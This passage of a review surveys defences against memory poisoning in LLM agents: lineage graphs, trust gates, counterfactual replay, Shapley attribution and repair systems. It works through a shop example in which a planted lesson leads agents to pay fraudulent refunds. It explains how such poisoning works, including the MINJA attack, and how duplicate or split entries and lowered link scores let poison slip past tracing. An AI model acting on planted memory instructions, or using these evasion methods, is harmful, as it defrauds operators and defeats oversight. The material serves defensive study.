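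Agents can still use untrusted entries to answer ordinary questions. When an agent attempts a sensitive action, such as sending money, a gate checks the trust levels of the entries related to the action's details. Depending on the operator's policy, the gate may refuse the action, ask the user, or have the agent try again without the untrusted text. It may also replace a suspicious detail, such as the recipient of a payment, with one from an authorised source.

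This gate might not stop the fraud in the shop. The recipient and amount of a refund come from the genuine order, not from L4. L4 does harm by leaving out the identity check, and a gate that looks at where payment details came from could miss that. If the shop treats all customer messages as external, nearly every lesson would come from an untrusted source, so the trust levels would not separate L1 from the honest lessons. The recorded links would be more useful after the discovery, when the operator could follow them forward from L1.

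MemLineage also keeps a log that makes tampering detectable. Deleting an entry adds a signed notice to the log but leaves the record of the original in place. Without this log, an attacker with access to the store could hide an entry's descendants by changing its links. Wang and colleagues found that few of the agent systems they surveyed reported any such protection.

### How a threshold loses the trail

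Ouyang and Hou show that a threshold can work for one step and fail in a longer chain. In their example, the LLM that scores the links becomes less confident at each step, so the weight of the Kth link is 0.9·0.7^(K−1).

| Link | Weight | Above τ = 0.3? | Above τ = 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.630 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 0.441 | Yes | No |
| 4 | 0.309 | Yes | No |
| 5 | 0.216 | No | No |

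With a threshold of 0.3, MemLineage follows the malicious source through four links and loses it at the fifth. The fifth entry then has no parent above the threshold, so MemLineage labels it trusted by default. Anything derived from that entry also appears trustworthy, unless it has another parent that is untrusted. The threshold must be below 0.216 to follow all five links, but an operator who tests only one step would conclude that any threshold below 0.9 is safe.

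Ouyang and Hou chose these weights for the example and did not measure them with a real LLM. Each weight compares an entry only with its immediate parent, so there is no obvious reason for the scores to fall steadily along the chain. But one link that scores too low breaks the trail. If an LLM recognises each link 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it recognises five in a row only 77% of the time.

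An attacker can also try to lower the score. In another scripted example, trusted material dominated the new entry and the untrusted parent had a weight of only 0.2, so a threshold of 0.3 missed it. A threshold of zero solves this because any link with a positive weight then counts. The agent might also save an entry without recording any parents. The operator can have the gate refuse sensitive actions based on such entries, but in Ouyang and Hou's test this also blocked a legitimate instruction that the user had saved directly.

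### Scripted tests and live models

MemLineage's main results come from scripted tests with no LLM. The script specified the attacker's text and the agent's response, and every item in the context had a weight of 1.

| Defence | Entry from an unregistered writer | Malicious entry saved under the agent's name | Agent's own summary of untrusted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Attack succeeds | Attack succeeds | Attack succeeds |
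| Signatures only | Blocked | Attack succeeds | Attack succeeds |
| MemLineage | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

These tests confirm that the software applies its rules correctly and that signatures alone miss entries like L2. They don't measure how often real agents would fall for the attacks, or how accurately an LLM would score the links.

The tests with live models were small. In one, a model summarised an untrusted document in its first session and had a chance to act on the summary in its second. Without a defence, GPT-5.3-Codex took the harmful action in 5 of 20 trials and GPT-5.4 mini in 2 of 10, but neither did with MemLineage. Ouyang and Hou calculate that the true failure rate could be as high as 16% even after 20 trials with no failures. GPT-5.2 never took the harmful action, with or without a defence.

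They also tested the gate on six banking cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the data that an agent reads. Without a defence, the attack succeeded in one case, and in all six when the researchers set the agent up to trust instructions in tool results. MemLineage blocked every attack in both setups. AgentDojo has no memory that lasts between sessions, so these results are evidence for the gate but not for the lineage graph.

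Blocking an attack also didn't always get the user's task done. The trusting agent completed only two of the six tasks when the gate just refused the payment, and four when the gate could substitute an authorised recipient or amount.

Louck argues that lineage-based defences are fundamentally unsound, and reports that attacks with a disguised origin succeeded up to 68% of the time against existing types of defence. This argument depends on the link to the source disappearing when an agent paraphrases the text. That can happen if the system infers links from the wording, but not if it records everything in the agent's context. The finding is therefore better evidence against the attributed rule than against lineage graphs in general.

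Louck's own system blocked all the attacks in the same tests. It gives every derived entry the lowest trust level among its sources, much as MemLineage does when every link counts. An untrusted entry can lead to a sensitive action only if two independent trusted parties confirm the relevant detail or the user approves that action. Ten copies of L1 would not count as confirmation. The guarantee depends on labelling every source correctly when it arrives. Louck's analysis also excludes memory shared between agents, so the analysis doesn't directly cover a store like the shop's.

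### Removing everything from a bad source

Many stores have no lineage graph but do record where each entry came from. Munirathinam (2026), in *memorywire*, tested how much this helps after a poisoning. memorywire is a common format for memory software, and each entry can have a field for its source. The test, PurgeBench, adds 30 malicious entries of five kinds to a store, runs a recovery procedure and calculates a score:

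RC = [2 · ER · UR / (ER + UR)] · RR

ER measures how much of the poison the procedure removed, UR how much useful content it kept, and RR how well it prevented the poison from coming back. The part in brackets is the harmonic mean of ER and UR, which is low if either of them is low. If a procedure scores 0.8 on ER, 0.9 on UR and 0.8 on RR, the harmonic mean is about 0.85 and the final score is about 0.68. The final score is zero if the procedure does nothing, because no poison is removed, or if it empties the store, because nothing useful is kept.

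Of the seven procedures Munirathinam compared, removing every entry from an untrusted source did best, with a score of 0.64. It eliminated four of the five kinds of poison: openly malicious entries, entries with a disguised origin, entries that stay inactive until later, and malicious procedures. Software that looks for suspicious wording scored only 0.036. It mainly detects hidden commands and leaked passwords, while the poison in this test consisted of plausible false statements.

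Munirathinam built both memorywire and PurgeBench, and acknowledges that this makes the result a self-evaluation. The test may also have been easier than removing poison discovered late. Removal by source eliminated the entries with a disguised origin, so their records apparently still listed an untrusted source. In the shop, the recorded source of L2 might be the honest agent that wrote it, in which case removal by source would leave L2 in place. Finding L2 requires a record of what that agent had read.

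The fifth kind of poison was a malicious instruction inside an otherwise legitimate entry from a trusted source. No procedure removed any of these without also destroying honest content. L3 has the same problem because a lineage graph can lead the operator to the entry but not to the line that needs to be removed. memorywire's recovery tool sets such entries aside for a person to review if it flags their wording as suspicious. Munirathinam suggests that future tools could cut out only the malicious passage.

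## Tracing harm to an entry when no lineage was recorded (2025 to 2026)

Without a lineage graph, an operator has to work backwards from the harm. Suppose the shop finds that an agent paid a fraudulent $280 refund without confirming the customer's identity. The agent had five entries in its prompt, including L4, and nothing shows which of them led it to skip the check. FLForensics starts from a similar incident in federated learning, but it needs stored model updates. With written lessons, the operator can test an entry more directly by removing it and running the event again.

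### Replaying the incident without one entry

*MemAudit* (Tan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) builds an auditing method around counterfactual replay. The operator needs the request q, the harmful output y, a list of the entries the agent retrieved, the store, and a copy of the agent that can run the event again. If nobody logged the retrieved entries, MemAudit repeats the search to reconstruct the list.

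MemAudit removes one retrieved entry m, has the agent handle the request again, and calculates how far the harm falls:

F(m) = h(q, y) − h(q, y₋ₘ)

Here y₋ₘ is the agent's output without m, and h is a harm score, set in the tests to 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it doesn't. If the shop's agent confirms the customer's identity once L4 is removed, F(L4) = 1 − 0 = 1. If the agent still skips the check after an entry about courier delays is removed, that entry scores 1 − 1 = 0. MemAudit adds up each entry's scores across incidents. It deletes nothing until it has scored every incident, so that one deletion can't distort later scores.

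MemAudit also checks whether an entry contradicts others on the same subject:

C(m) = Σ w(m, m′)·sim(m, m′)

The sum runs over the entries m′ that are close to m in meaning. Here sim is the similarity between m and m′, and w is how strongly they contradict each other, as rated by a small language model. If L1 fully contradicts two sound entries about identity checks, with similarities of 0.8 and 0.7, it scores 1.5.

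The final score is a weighted sum:

D(m) = α·F̃(m) + (1 − α)·C̃(m)

The tildes mean that both scores have been rescaled to be comparable, and α is 0.6 by default. The operator then removes the entries with the highest D.

### What the tests found

Tan and colleagues tested MemAudit against MINJA, an attack in which a malicious user sends only ordinary requests and gets the agent to save harmful records itself. In the question-answering test, the records were designed to make the agent shift its multiple-choice answer to a different letter whenever a question contained the word "food". In the simulated online shop, the records were meant to steer customers looking for a toothbrush to a particular product, and the attack counted as successful only if the agent bought it.

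The table gives attack success rates in percent. Every method removed the same number of entries.

| Task and model | Before | Random deletion | Most often retrieved | Most contradictory | MemAudit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, GPT-4o | 70.0 | 74.0 | 67.0 | 58.0 | 0.0 |
| Questions, GPT-4o mini | 50.0 | 49.0 | 52.0 | 58.0 | 0.0 |
| Questions, DeepSeek | 70.0 | 70.0 | 73.0 | 77.0 | 10.0 |
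| Agent task, GPT-4o | 83.3 | 87.3 | 69.2 | 78.3 | 0.0 |
| Agent task, GPT-4o mini | 80.0 | 82.2 | 77.2 | 67.7 | 0.0 |
| Agent task, DeepSeek | 80.0 | 77.7 | 66.2 | 79.1 | 0.0 |

Neither of MemAudit's two scores was enough alone. With GPT-4o, the attack success rate on the questions was still 32% with replay alone and 46% with contradiction alone. On the agent task, either score alone left nearly half of the attacks working.

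The zeros probably overstate MemAudit's performance somewhat. They depend heavily on α. On the questions with GPT-4o, the attack success rate was 34% at α = 0.4 and 29% at α = 0.8. The tests that identify 0.6 as the best value use the same tasks as the main results, and the final check repeats the tasks that supplied the incidents, so a clean-up could do worse on new requests. The results also don't show how many honest entries MemAudit deleted.

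MemAudit stopped working when a larger share of the store was malicious. On the agent task, it cut attack success to zero when 10% or 15% of entries were poisoned, but at 24% the success rate was 80% to 87%, no better than before the clean-up. On the questions, it worked with 20% of entries poisoned but failed at 25%, where 40% to 70% of attacks still succeeded. In such cases, Tan and colleagues suggest restoring an earlier copy of the store or cleaning all of it.

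### Why duplicates hide each other

Tan and colleagues attribute the failure to malicious entries that support one another. Suppose entries A and B both tell the agent to skip the identity check, and either one alone is enough to make it do so.

| Entries left in the store | Harm |
|---|---|
| A and B | 1 |
| B only | 1 |
| A only | 1 |
| Neither | 0 |

Removing A leaves the harm at 1, so F(A) = 1 − 1 = 0. F(B) is zero for the same reason. Replay therefore assigns no harm to either entry, although together they caused all of it.

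The contradiction score can make this worse because it works somewhat like a majority vote. In an experiment in *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026), a user had 20 Spotify playlists, and the attacker added three differently worded entries that gave the number as 15. If the store records the true number once and all the entries are equally similar, each false entry contradicts one other entry, while the true one contradicts three. Replay gives all three false entries zero and the true entry gets the highest contradiction score, so MemAudit would delete the true entry first.

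Karunanidhi's false entries made up 1.2% of the store, yet they cut the agent's accuracy from 85% to 30%. A screening system that was good at spotting hidden instructions rejected none of the 360. Karunanidhi did not test MemAudit, but the experiment suggests that the share of poison in the whole store is a poor guide to whether replay will work, because a few copies on one subject may be enough to defeat it.

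GPT-4o and the other models in the MemAudit tests are old, but newer models have the same difficulty with duplicates. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, asked models about long documents that stated the same fact in several places. Of the questions GPT-6.1 Sol had answered correctly, it still got 94% right when they hid one statement of the fact, but only 53% when they hid every statement they had found. So for about 41% of the questions, hiding one copy wrongly suggested that the answer didn't depend on the fact. That figure comes from only 32 questions, but the figures for three other models were similar, from 46% to 56%.

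The model can also fall back on what it learned in training. *Cited but Unused*, a 2026 paper on retrieved evidence, gives this as one reason why removing a passage reveals little about where an answer came from. Removing single passages scored between 0.54 and 0.67 across six models, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

### Testing each text by itself

Another approach is to ask whether an entry could have caused the harm alone. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, had already done this for systems that answer questions from a large collection of documents. Their method, RAGForensics, starts when a user reports a wrong answer:

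1. It retrieves the K texts most similar to the question.
2. It shows an LLM one text at a time and asks whether that text tries to induce the reported answer, regardless of whether the answer is true.
3. It removes the texts that the LLM flags and searches again, so that lower-ranked texts move up.
4. It stops when it has found K texts that the LLM considers harmless.

Extra copies of a poisoned text don't make it harder for RAGForensics to find, because the LLM judges each copy separately and the search continues until no more turn up. On three datasets, with five poisoned texts per question, RAGForensics missed at most 3.2% of the poison and wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of the honest texts. It did about as well with 40 poisoned texts per question. A simpler method, in which the answering model explained which texts it had used, missed 17% to 33% of the poison in the two attacks that used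 plausible false text.

RAGForensics works only if the text visibly points to the wrong answer. Later that year, *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) tested it against four attacks that make the system refuse to answer. RAGForensics missed 54% to 87% of the poisoned texts on two datasets, because instructions inside those texts misled the LLM judging them. After the clean-up, 55% to 97% of these attacks still succeeded across five datasets.

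Their newer method, RAGOrigin, scores each text instead of asking an LLM for a verdict on it. The score is the average, after rescaling, of three measures: how similar the text is to the question, how well a small LLM can predict the question from the text, and how likely that LLM is to produce the wrong answer when it reads only this text. RAGOrigin then splits the texts into high-scoring and low-scoring groups. To decide how many search results to examine, it gives the system successive batches of K texts and stops once half of the batches no longer produce the wrong answer. For example, if the first three batches produce the wrong answer and the next three don't, it examines those six batches.

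In the same tests, RAGOrigin found almost all of the poisoned texts and wrongly flagged at most 3% of the honest ones. Removing the texts it flagged cut the attack success rate to 1% or less. Tracing each incident took about two seconds on a machine with eight GPUs and cost less than a tenth of a cent.

These figures are much better than MemAudit's at high levels of poisoning, but the problem was easier. Each malicious text was written for a known question and could produce the wrong answer on its own. If an attacker splits a message between two entries, as in some of the *MemPoison* cases, neither half does any harm alone. Replay handles that case well because removing either half stops the attack.

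| Test | Two copies of a message | Two halves of a message |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one entry at a time | Finds neither | Finds both |
| Try one entry at a time | Finds both | Finds neither |

### Removing groups, and what it costs

Testing every combination of entries would handle both cases. The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit, adds the entries in every possible order and averages how much each one changes the result. Two copies get ½ each, because whichever comes first raises the harm from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing. Two halves also get ½ each, because whichever comes last causes the harm. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) makes the same comparison for teams of agents. When every agent has an identical clone, removing one agent at a time gives them all zero credit, while a reasonable method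 should give both clones equal credit.

An attacker can still dilute the score by adding copies. Ten copies get 0.1 each, so an operator who investigates only entries above 0.3 would miss them all. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) treats this dilution as an advantage because it discourages publishers from submitting duplicates for payment. An operator tracing poison, however, has to add up the scores of similar entries before deciding which to investigate.

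The larger problem is the number of replays, since five retrieved entries have 32 possible combinations and 20 have more than a million. Sampling only some of the orders in which entries can be added reduces the work. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) found that removing one item at a time is less accurate but reasonable when computation is limited. Testing only the retrieved entries also misses copies that ranked too low to be retrieved. If the store has ten copies of an entry and the agent reads five, removing those five may bring in the others.

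Grouping entries that make the same claim and removing each group at once takes less work. Yuan and colleagues tried this, using software to find the copies of a fact. On three models, hiding the copies the software found achieved 78% of the additional effect of hiding every copy the team had identified. Hiding everything that contained a key phrase worked at least as well but covered three times as much of the document. In a lesson store, a group that broad would probably include honest advice. Removing every entry about small refunds might stop the fraud, but it wouldn't show that all of those entries were malicious.

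### What a replay has to reproduce

A replay is informative only if the missing entry is the only thing that has changed. In the shop, the order database now marks the $280 order as refunded. An agent that sees this will decline to pay again whichever entry the operator removes, so all five entries would score 1. The operator has to restore the order's record to its state before the payment.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, show that omitting one piece of state from a saved copy can make a replay differ from the original run. They used a scripted agent, with no LLM, in an environment where tools sometimes failed at random. They saved 24 situations partway through a task, restored them, and compared what happened next with the original run. When tools failed 5% of the time, 9 of the 24 replays differed from the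 original, and at 20%, 20 did. The saved copies had left out the state of the environment's random number generator. Once the researchers saved that too, all 24 matched.

Five replays from the same saved copy always agreed, even when they all differed from the original run. An operator therefore needs to replay the incident with nothing removed and compare the result with the log. The differences never changed the final outcome in these tests, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not measure whether such differences would affect an agent run by an LLM.

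An LLM's output may vary from run to run. Suppose the shop's agent skips the identity check 70% of the time when L4 is present, and the other four entries have no effect. If the operator replays the incident once without each of those four, each has a 30% chance of looking responsible. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%. Repeating each replay and comparing how often the harm occurs reduces these false alarms. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) applies this approach to the individual steps of an agent's run, though Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that its validation used only two artificial models.

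Despite these difficulties, Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that a replay is better evidence than an explanation based on the log. A log shows that an entry was present when the agent failed, but not that the agent would have behaved differently without it.

### From L4 back to L1

Even a perfect replay of the refund identifies only L4, because L4 is the entry the agent read. If the search didn't return L1, MemAudit never tests it by replay. Deleting L4 stops this route to the fraud, but L1, L2 and L3 remain in the store, where another agent can use them to write a new version of L4.

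In principle, the operator could remove the older entries one at a time, each at the point it was written, and rerun every later session. If the shop had 300 sessions that each produced one entry, this would take about 45,000 session replays. *MemTrace* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) rules out this kind of full replay as too expensive, and adds that later steps may fail for other reasons even after the original error is corrected.

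They tested whether an LLM could use records to find the original error instead. They collected 160 failures from four memory systems, with a detailed record of which operations used which data, and gave the LLM the correct answer to each question. GPT-5.4 identified the faulty operation in 19% of cases when it read the whole log, 38% when it followed the recorded links, and 46% when it searched the log for keywords. Keyword search tended to jump to steps near the final answer, which in the shop would mean stopping at L4. On mem0, where more of the errors began when the system wrote or updated a memory, following links did slightly better than keyword search, at 59% against 55%. The failures were ordinary mistakes, not attacks, and the records were much better than the shop's.

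An operator without such records has three main kinds of evidence for linking L4 to L1, and each can mislead.

**Timestamps** can rule out entries written after L4, since L4 can't derive from them, but every older entry remains a candidate. Timestamps can also be wrong. Deng and colleagues found that mem0 sometimes changed a memory's date during an update without changing its content, which can make an original entry appear newer than the one derived from it.

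**Retrieval logs** are more useful because they show what an agent had read before it wrote an entry, but whether they exist depends on the software. Leong (2026) points out in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* that an agent's log of tool calls includes the searches it requests, but not the entries that the software automatically inserts into the prompt, unless developers log that step separately. Repeating an old search is a poor substitute if the store has since changed. Like the sound rule, a complete log includes entries that the agent read but didn't use. *More Memory, Worse Agents* builds lists of ancestors from such records and cautions that these associations can't establish a cause.

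Memory logs may also miss influence that passes through the conversation. *When Errors Become Memories* (2026) found that errors in multi-turn conversations persisted mainly through memory, but removing nearly all of their effect required repairing both the memory and the later questions.

Tracing by **textual similarity** requires no logs. *Memory Is a Derivation* (Liu and Zhao, 2026) examined 400 memories, using keyword search to find up to 12 earlier passages that might support each one. The search found enough support for nearly 60% of the memories whose own citations were inadequate. About a fifth of all the memories remained unsupported, and the evidence for a sound memory was often spread over several conversations.

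This search looks for text that supports a lesson, so it may lead the operator away from the attacker's entry. The text that best supports L2's advice on quick payment is the honest record of the $320 refund, and L1 shares few words with either. Similarity works better for tracing forward from L1, once the operator has found it. Yang and colleagues had an LLM look for exact, reworded and partial copies of a known attack text in the stores they had poisoned, but an operator who has only L4 doesn't yet know what text to look for.

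The operator could combine this evidence with replay and work back one step at a time. Suppose the logs show that the agent read five entries before writing L4. The operator reruns that session five times, leaving out a different entry each time, and looks for the identity check in the new procedure. If removing L3 restores the check, the operator moves on to the session that produced L3, which had 13 entries in its prompt, and then to the one that produced L2. If the L2 session also had five entries, the search takes 23 replays, or 230 with ten repetitions of each.

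Duplicates can interrupt this search at any step. Before an agent wrote L3, several others might have followed L1 and recorded their own quick refunds. Removing L2 alone would then leave L3 almost unchanged, so the operator would have to remove L2 and its duplicates together and trace each one back separately.

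## Withdrawing derived lessons and rebuilding the sound ones (2026)

Once the shop's operator has traced L1 forward to L2, L3 and L4, deleting all four is simplest, but it would also discard L3's sound advice. The operator could instead withdraw the three descendants and rebuild the advice that honest material still supports. Ameur and colleagues restored the agent's score by summarising the affected sessions again, which suggests that rebuilding can be worth the effort. Several methods from 2026 try to rebuild selectively, but they use different criteria for honest support.

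### When a belief can outlive its source

The idea of keeping a conclusion that has other support is much older than LLMs. *Truth Maintenance Systems for Problem Solving* (Doyle, 1977) described a program that records the reasons for each of its beliefs, so that it can update them efficiently when someone withdraws an assumption. A belief may have several of these reasons, called justifications. The program keeps the belief as long as at least one justification is well-founded, meaning that it traces back to the program's basic assumptions without circular reasoning.

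Suppose an agent believes, based on a customer's report and the courier's tracking record, that a parcel is lost. If the customer turns out to have lied, the tracking record still supports the belief. But if the courier marked the parcel as lost only because the same customer reported it, both pieces of evidence come from the customer, and the agent should drop the belief.

Poisoned lessons often support one another in this way. Suppose a second agent also followed L1, paid a $150 refund and saved L5, a lesson that also recommends quick payment. L2 and L5 agree, and L3 might cite both. Both describe real refunds, but the agents' only reason to skip the identity check came from L1. If a clean-up deleted L2 and then accepted L5 as independent support for L3, the bad advice would survive. Support for that advice has to come from outside L1's lineage.

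Circular support causes a similar problem. If an agent revises L3 after reading L4, each entry cites the other, and a program that checked one link at a time would find both supported. *Truth-Maintenance Procedure*, a set of lecture notes, describes how a truth maintenance system avoids this when its recorded reasons change. The system first marks the affected belief and everything that depends on it as undecided, then accepts each one only if it finds a well-founded justification for it. L3 and L4 would both start as undecided, so neither could count as support for the other.

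Lessons written by an LLM fit this scheme only loosely, because agents don't derive them by fixed rules. An entry with enough honest support to keep can still get its wording or emphasis from L1, so it may differ from the entry the shop would have had without the attack.

### How MemoRepair withdraws and rebuilds

MemoRepair, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in May 2026, also suspends everything affected before deciding what to keep. It works in five steps:

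1. It follows the recorded influence links forward from the bad entry and withdraws every entry it reaches. Agents cannot use any of them during the repair.
2. It decides how to replace each descendant. It can recompute a cached result, have a summary or procedure rewritten from surviving material, or retrain a skill held in a model's weights. If too little clean material survives, it removes the entry for good.
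3. It lists the prerequisites of each replacement, meaning the other withdrawn entries that it must replace first, and selects the replacements worth making.
4. It builds the selected replacements in order and validates each one.
5. It republishes a replacement only if that replacement and all its prerequisites have passed. The rest stay withdrawn.

Withdrawing every affected entry first means that agents temporarily lose sound advice as well as bad. When Zhao and colleagues left out this step, repair took about half as long, but those entries all remained available until the repair finished. In the shop, agents could have kept paying refunds under L4 while the operator rewrote it.

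Validation depends on the kind of entry. For a rewritten procedure, it combines a format check with a test on tasks. The format check alone passed 88.6% of faulty replacements and the task test alone passed 29.8%, while the complete set of checks passed none. A new L4 that still skipped the identity check could have a valid format, so the shop would need a test that requests a small refund to see whether the identity check happens. Someone has to think of that test, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a replacement can pass every test and still be wrong in situations the tests don't cover.

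### Choosing what to rebuild

MemoRepair gives each possible replacement i a value w_i and a cost c_i. It chooses the set S that maximises

Σ (w_i − λ·c_i)

where the sum runs over the replacements in S, and S must include every prerequisite of its members. The operator sets λ, which determines how heavily cost counts. Zhao and colleagues used λ = 0.3 in their main experiments.

Suppose L2 has value 1 and cost 1, L3 has value 0.5 and cost 2, and L4 has value 1 and cost 1. Their net values are then 0.7, −0.1 and 0.7. If L3 requires a new L2, and L4 requires a new L3, there are four permitted choices:

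| Entries rebuilt | Total value | Total cost | Value − 0.3 × cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| L2 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 |
| L2 and L3 | 1.5 | 3 | 0.6 |
| L2, L3 and L4 | 2.5 | 4 | 1.3 |

Rebuilding all three is best because L3, though not worth rebuilding on its own, makes L4 possible. Evaluating each entry separately would mean rejecting L3 and stopping at 0.7. When λ is above 0.5, it is better to stop at L2, and when λ is above 1, it is better to rebuild nothing.

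A store with hundreds of descendants has far too many combinations to list, so MemoRepair converts the choice into a minimum-cut problem, which standard algorithms solve exactly. The problem resembles a network of pipes between a source and a drain. Each entry with a positive net value has a pipe from the source, and each entry with a negative one has a pipe to the drain. The capacity of each of these pipes is the size of the entry's net value. Pipes too large to cut lead from each entry to its prerequisites. The algorithm separates the source from the drain by cutting as little capacity as possible. Here, it cuts only L3's pipe to the drain, which has a capacity of 0.1. The entries still connected to the source are the ones to rebuild, and their total net value is 0.7 + 0.7 − 0.1 = 1.3.

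The calculation is exact, but the operator has to supply the values, costs and prerequisites, and mistakes in these could matter more than the algorithm. In the shop, L2 may be impossible to rebuild, because L1 was the only reason the refund it describes went out without a check. An LLM could still rewrite L3 from the dozen sound entries that the first version used. But if the operator lists L2 as a prerequisite for L3, MemoRepair can't rebuild L3 or L4 either.

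### How much came back

Zhao and colleagues tested MemoRepair on ToolBench, which contains records of agents calling software tools, and MemoryArena, which contains long series of related tasks. They invalidated entries by deleting them, correcting them, or changing the tools they described. The table shows the share of repairable descendants that returned to service and the cost relative to attempting every possible repair.

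| Test and event | Restored by MemoRepair (%) | Restored by trying every repair (%) | Relative cost of MemoRepair |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolBench, deletion | 22.4 | 24.6 | 0.61 |
| ToolBench, correction | 45.1 | 48.8 | 0.57 |
| ToolBench, tool change | 36.5 | 38.7 | 0.66 |
| MemoryArena, deletion | 5.1 | 5.5 | 0.62 |
| MemoryArena, correction | 33.1 | 35.6 | 0.76 |
| MemoryArena, tool change | 17.0 | 18.4 | 0.64 |

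The selection rule recovers over 90% of what exhaustive repair recovers, with much less work. On ToolBench deletions, a simpler rule that picked replacements by their ratio of value to work restored less (20.3%) and took more work (0.72).

MemoRepair was less successful at rebuilding. Even when it tried every repair, about three quarters of the repairable descendants on ToolBench stayed out of service after a deletion, and nearly 95% did on MemoryArena. Many of the MemoryArena entries needed the deleted entry as an input, so nothing could replace them. Corrections went much better because they supply a replacement for the bad entry. Replacing L1 with the shop's genuine policy may therefore save more of L1's descendants than only deleting it.

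For comparison, Zhao and colleagues made the same changes in six existing memory systems, including mem0, A-MEM and Zep. On ToolBench, these systems left 69.8% to 93.1% of the affected entries still usable across the three kinds of event, and 69.8% to 88.7% after deletions alone. None of the six was designed to carry changes over to derived entries.

MemoRepair left 0% usable, but this is not an empirical finding. The tests assumed a complete lineage graph, and MemoRepair withdraws everything that the graph connects to the bad entry, so the result had to be zero. When Zhao and colleagues removed some of the links, the figure rose quickly:

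| Links missing (%) | Affected entries still usable (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 8.6 |
| 1 | 17.7 |
| 2 | 34.2 |
| 5 | 61.8 |

As with MemLineage's threshold, one missing link can hide every entry beyond it. The figures are roughly what one would expect if MemoRepair had to follow about 19 links in a row to reach each affected entry. With 1% of links missing, the chance that all 19 are present is 0.99¹⁹, or about 83%, so MemoRepair would miss about 17% of affected entries. Real graphs branch, so this comparison is rough, but it shows why a record that is 99% complete can still give poor protection.

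### Keeping entries that have other support

Dependency-guided rollback repair tries to withdraw less. In *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) start from a failed task and a list of the faulty memories behind it, which a separate detector must supply. Their dependency graph covers the whole run, including the agent's memories, claims, plans, tool calls and answers. The method traces the faults forward through the graph, keeps affected steps that have independent support, and reruns only the unsupported steps that the final answer needs.

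A claim or plan has independent support if at least one item it directly relied on lies outside the affected part of the graph. Affected items can't support one another, so this test handles L2 and L5 correctly when they are the only support for a claim. But one sound source is enough to keep a whole step, even if it supports only part of the content. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a plan that sets both a destination and a budget is kept if one unaffected source supports the destination.

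This rule would probably keep L3, because a dozen sound entries support it, although none of them supports its line on refunds. L4 could then stay because L3 supports it. A further rule removes an unsupported derived memory only if it repeats a specific detail from the faulty one, such as a number, date or identifier. L2 doesn't mention L1's $500 limit, so it might stay too. The method is better suited to wrong facts, such as a false delivery date, than to bad advice that agents restate in general terms.

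In 150 test cases covering shopping, travel and customer support, rollback repair with GPT-4o corrected 85.3% of the failed answers. The best alternative, in which an LLM judged what to repair, corrected 77.3%. Rollback repair also used 42% fewer LLM calls, and both methods preserved all the sound memories.

The corrections did not last as well, however. Wang and colleagues asked the last question of each corrected case again, using the repaired store, and the failure returned in 26.6% of them. For the LLM judge, the figure was 12.1%. Combining the two measures gives the share of all cases in which the first answer was right and stayed right:

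| Method | Answer corrected (%) | Failure returned (% of corrected cases) | Corrected and stayed correct (% of all cases) | LLM calls per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback repair | 85.3 | 26.6 | 63 | 5.7 |
| LLM judge | 77.3 | 12.1 | 68 | 9.8 |
| Rollback repair, rerunning nearly every step | 84.0 | 7.1 | 78 | 24.0 |

An operator concerned about future sessions would therefore do better with broader reruns, despite the expense. The rate at which corrected failures return varies between tests, however. In a second test of 50 longer procedural tasks, most with several poisoned memories, rollback repair corrected 68.0% of answers, and only 5.9% of the corrected failures returned. In the main test, failures returned most often for outdated facts that should already have been deleted or updated.

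Neither test provides much evidence about withdrawing derived lessons. In the main test, the method considered 143 derived memories for withdrawal, classified 141 as independently supported, and withdrew none. The improvement came almost entirely from deleting the known faulty memories and rerunning steps.

### Different repairs for beliefs, summaries and actions

Li and colleagues designed MemTX for a store that several agents share. When someone withdraws a record, MemTX follows its descendants and treats each according to its type. It permanently revokes derived beliefs. It quarantines summaries, customer profiles and shared copies so an agent can rebuild them from surviving sources. If a descendant is an action, MemTX records a step to compensate for it where possible, and otherwise logs it as an effect that has escaped.

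In the shop, MemTX could revoke L2 as a belief, quarantine L3 as a summary, and log the $320 refund as an escaped effect. This division is sensible because L3 contains sound material worth rebuilding. MemTX also tries to prevent such losses by blocking irreversible actions while relevant memory changes are still provisional.

Li and colleagues wrote 90 test cases in which agents write to one store, with conflicting updates, withdrawn facts and polluted tool results. Thirty were legitimate tasks, so a system couldn't score well by refusing everything. Across five models, MemTX handled 76% to 96% of cases correctly and ranked first on four. On the fifth, GPT-5.5, it scored 75.6%, while a rival system that the researchers had modified to withdraw descendants scored 77.8%, a difference that was not statistically significant. When they removed the ability to withdraw descendants from MemTX, its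 success rate fell by about 11 percentage points.

In a separate set of 24 refund episodes, MemTX was the only method that never allowed an irreversible action based on a wrong value, whichever model it used. On GPT-5.5, the rival with the higher score allowed such an action in a quarter of the episodes.

An automated check of 5.5 million possible states of a small store found no case in which MemTX left a recorded descendant active. Like MemoRepair's zero, this result covers only recorded descendants, and MemTX relies on agents to declare what they copied. In one group of harder cases, an agent copied private information into a shared summary and then acted on it. All nine methods, including MemTX, failed every such case with every model. GPT-5.5 copied the text without declaring where it came from, so MemTX had no link to follow. Software that automatically logged everything in the agent's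 prompt would have recorded that link.

MemTX also leaves the rebuilding to the agent. In a scripted version of the harder cases, with no LLM, MemTX failed two that had especially long chains of descendants. It had withdrawn every bad record, but the script did not produce a correct replacement within the test's limit.

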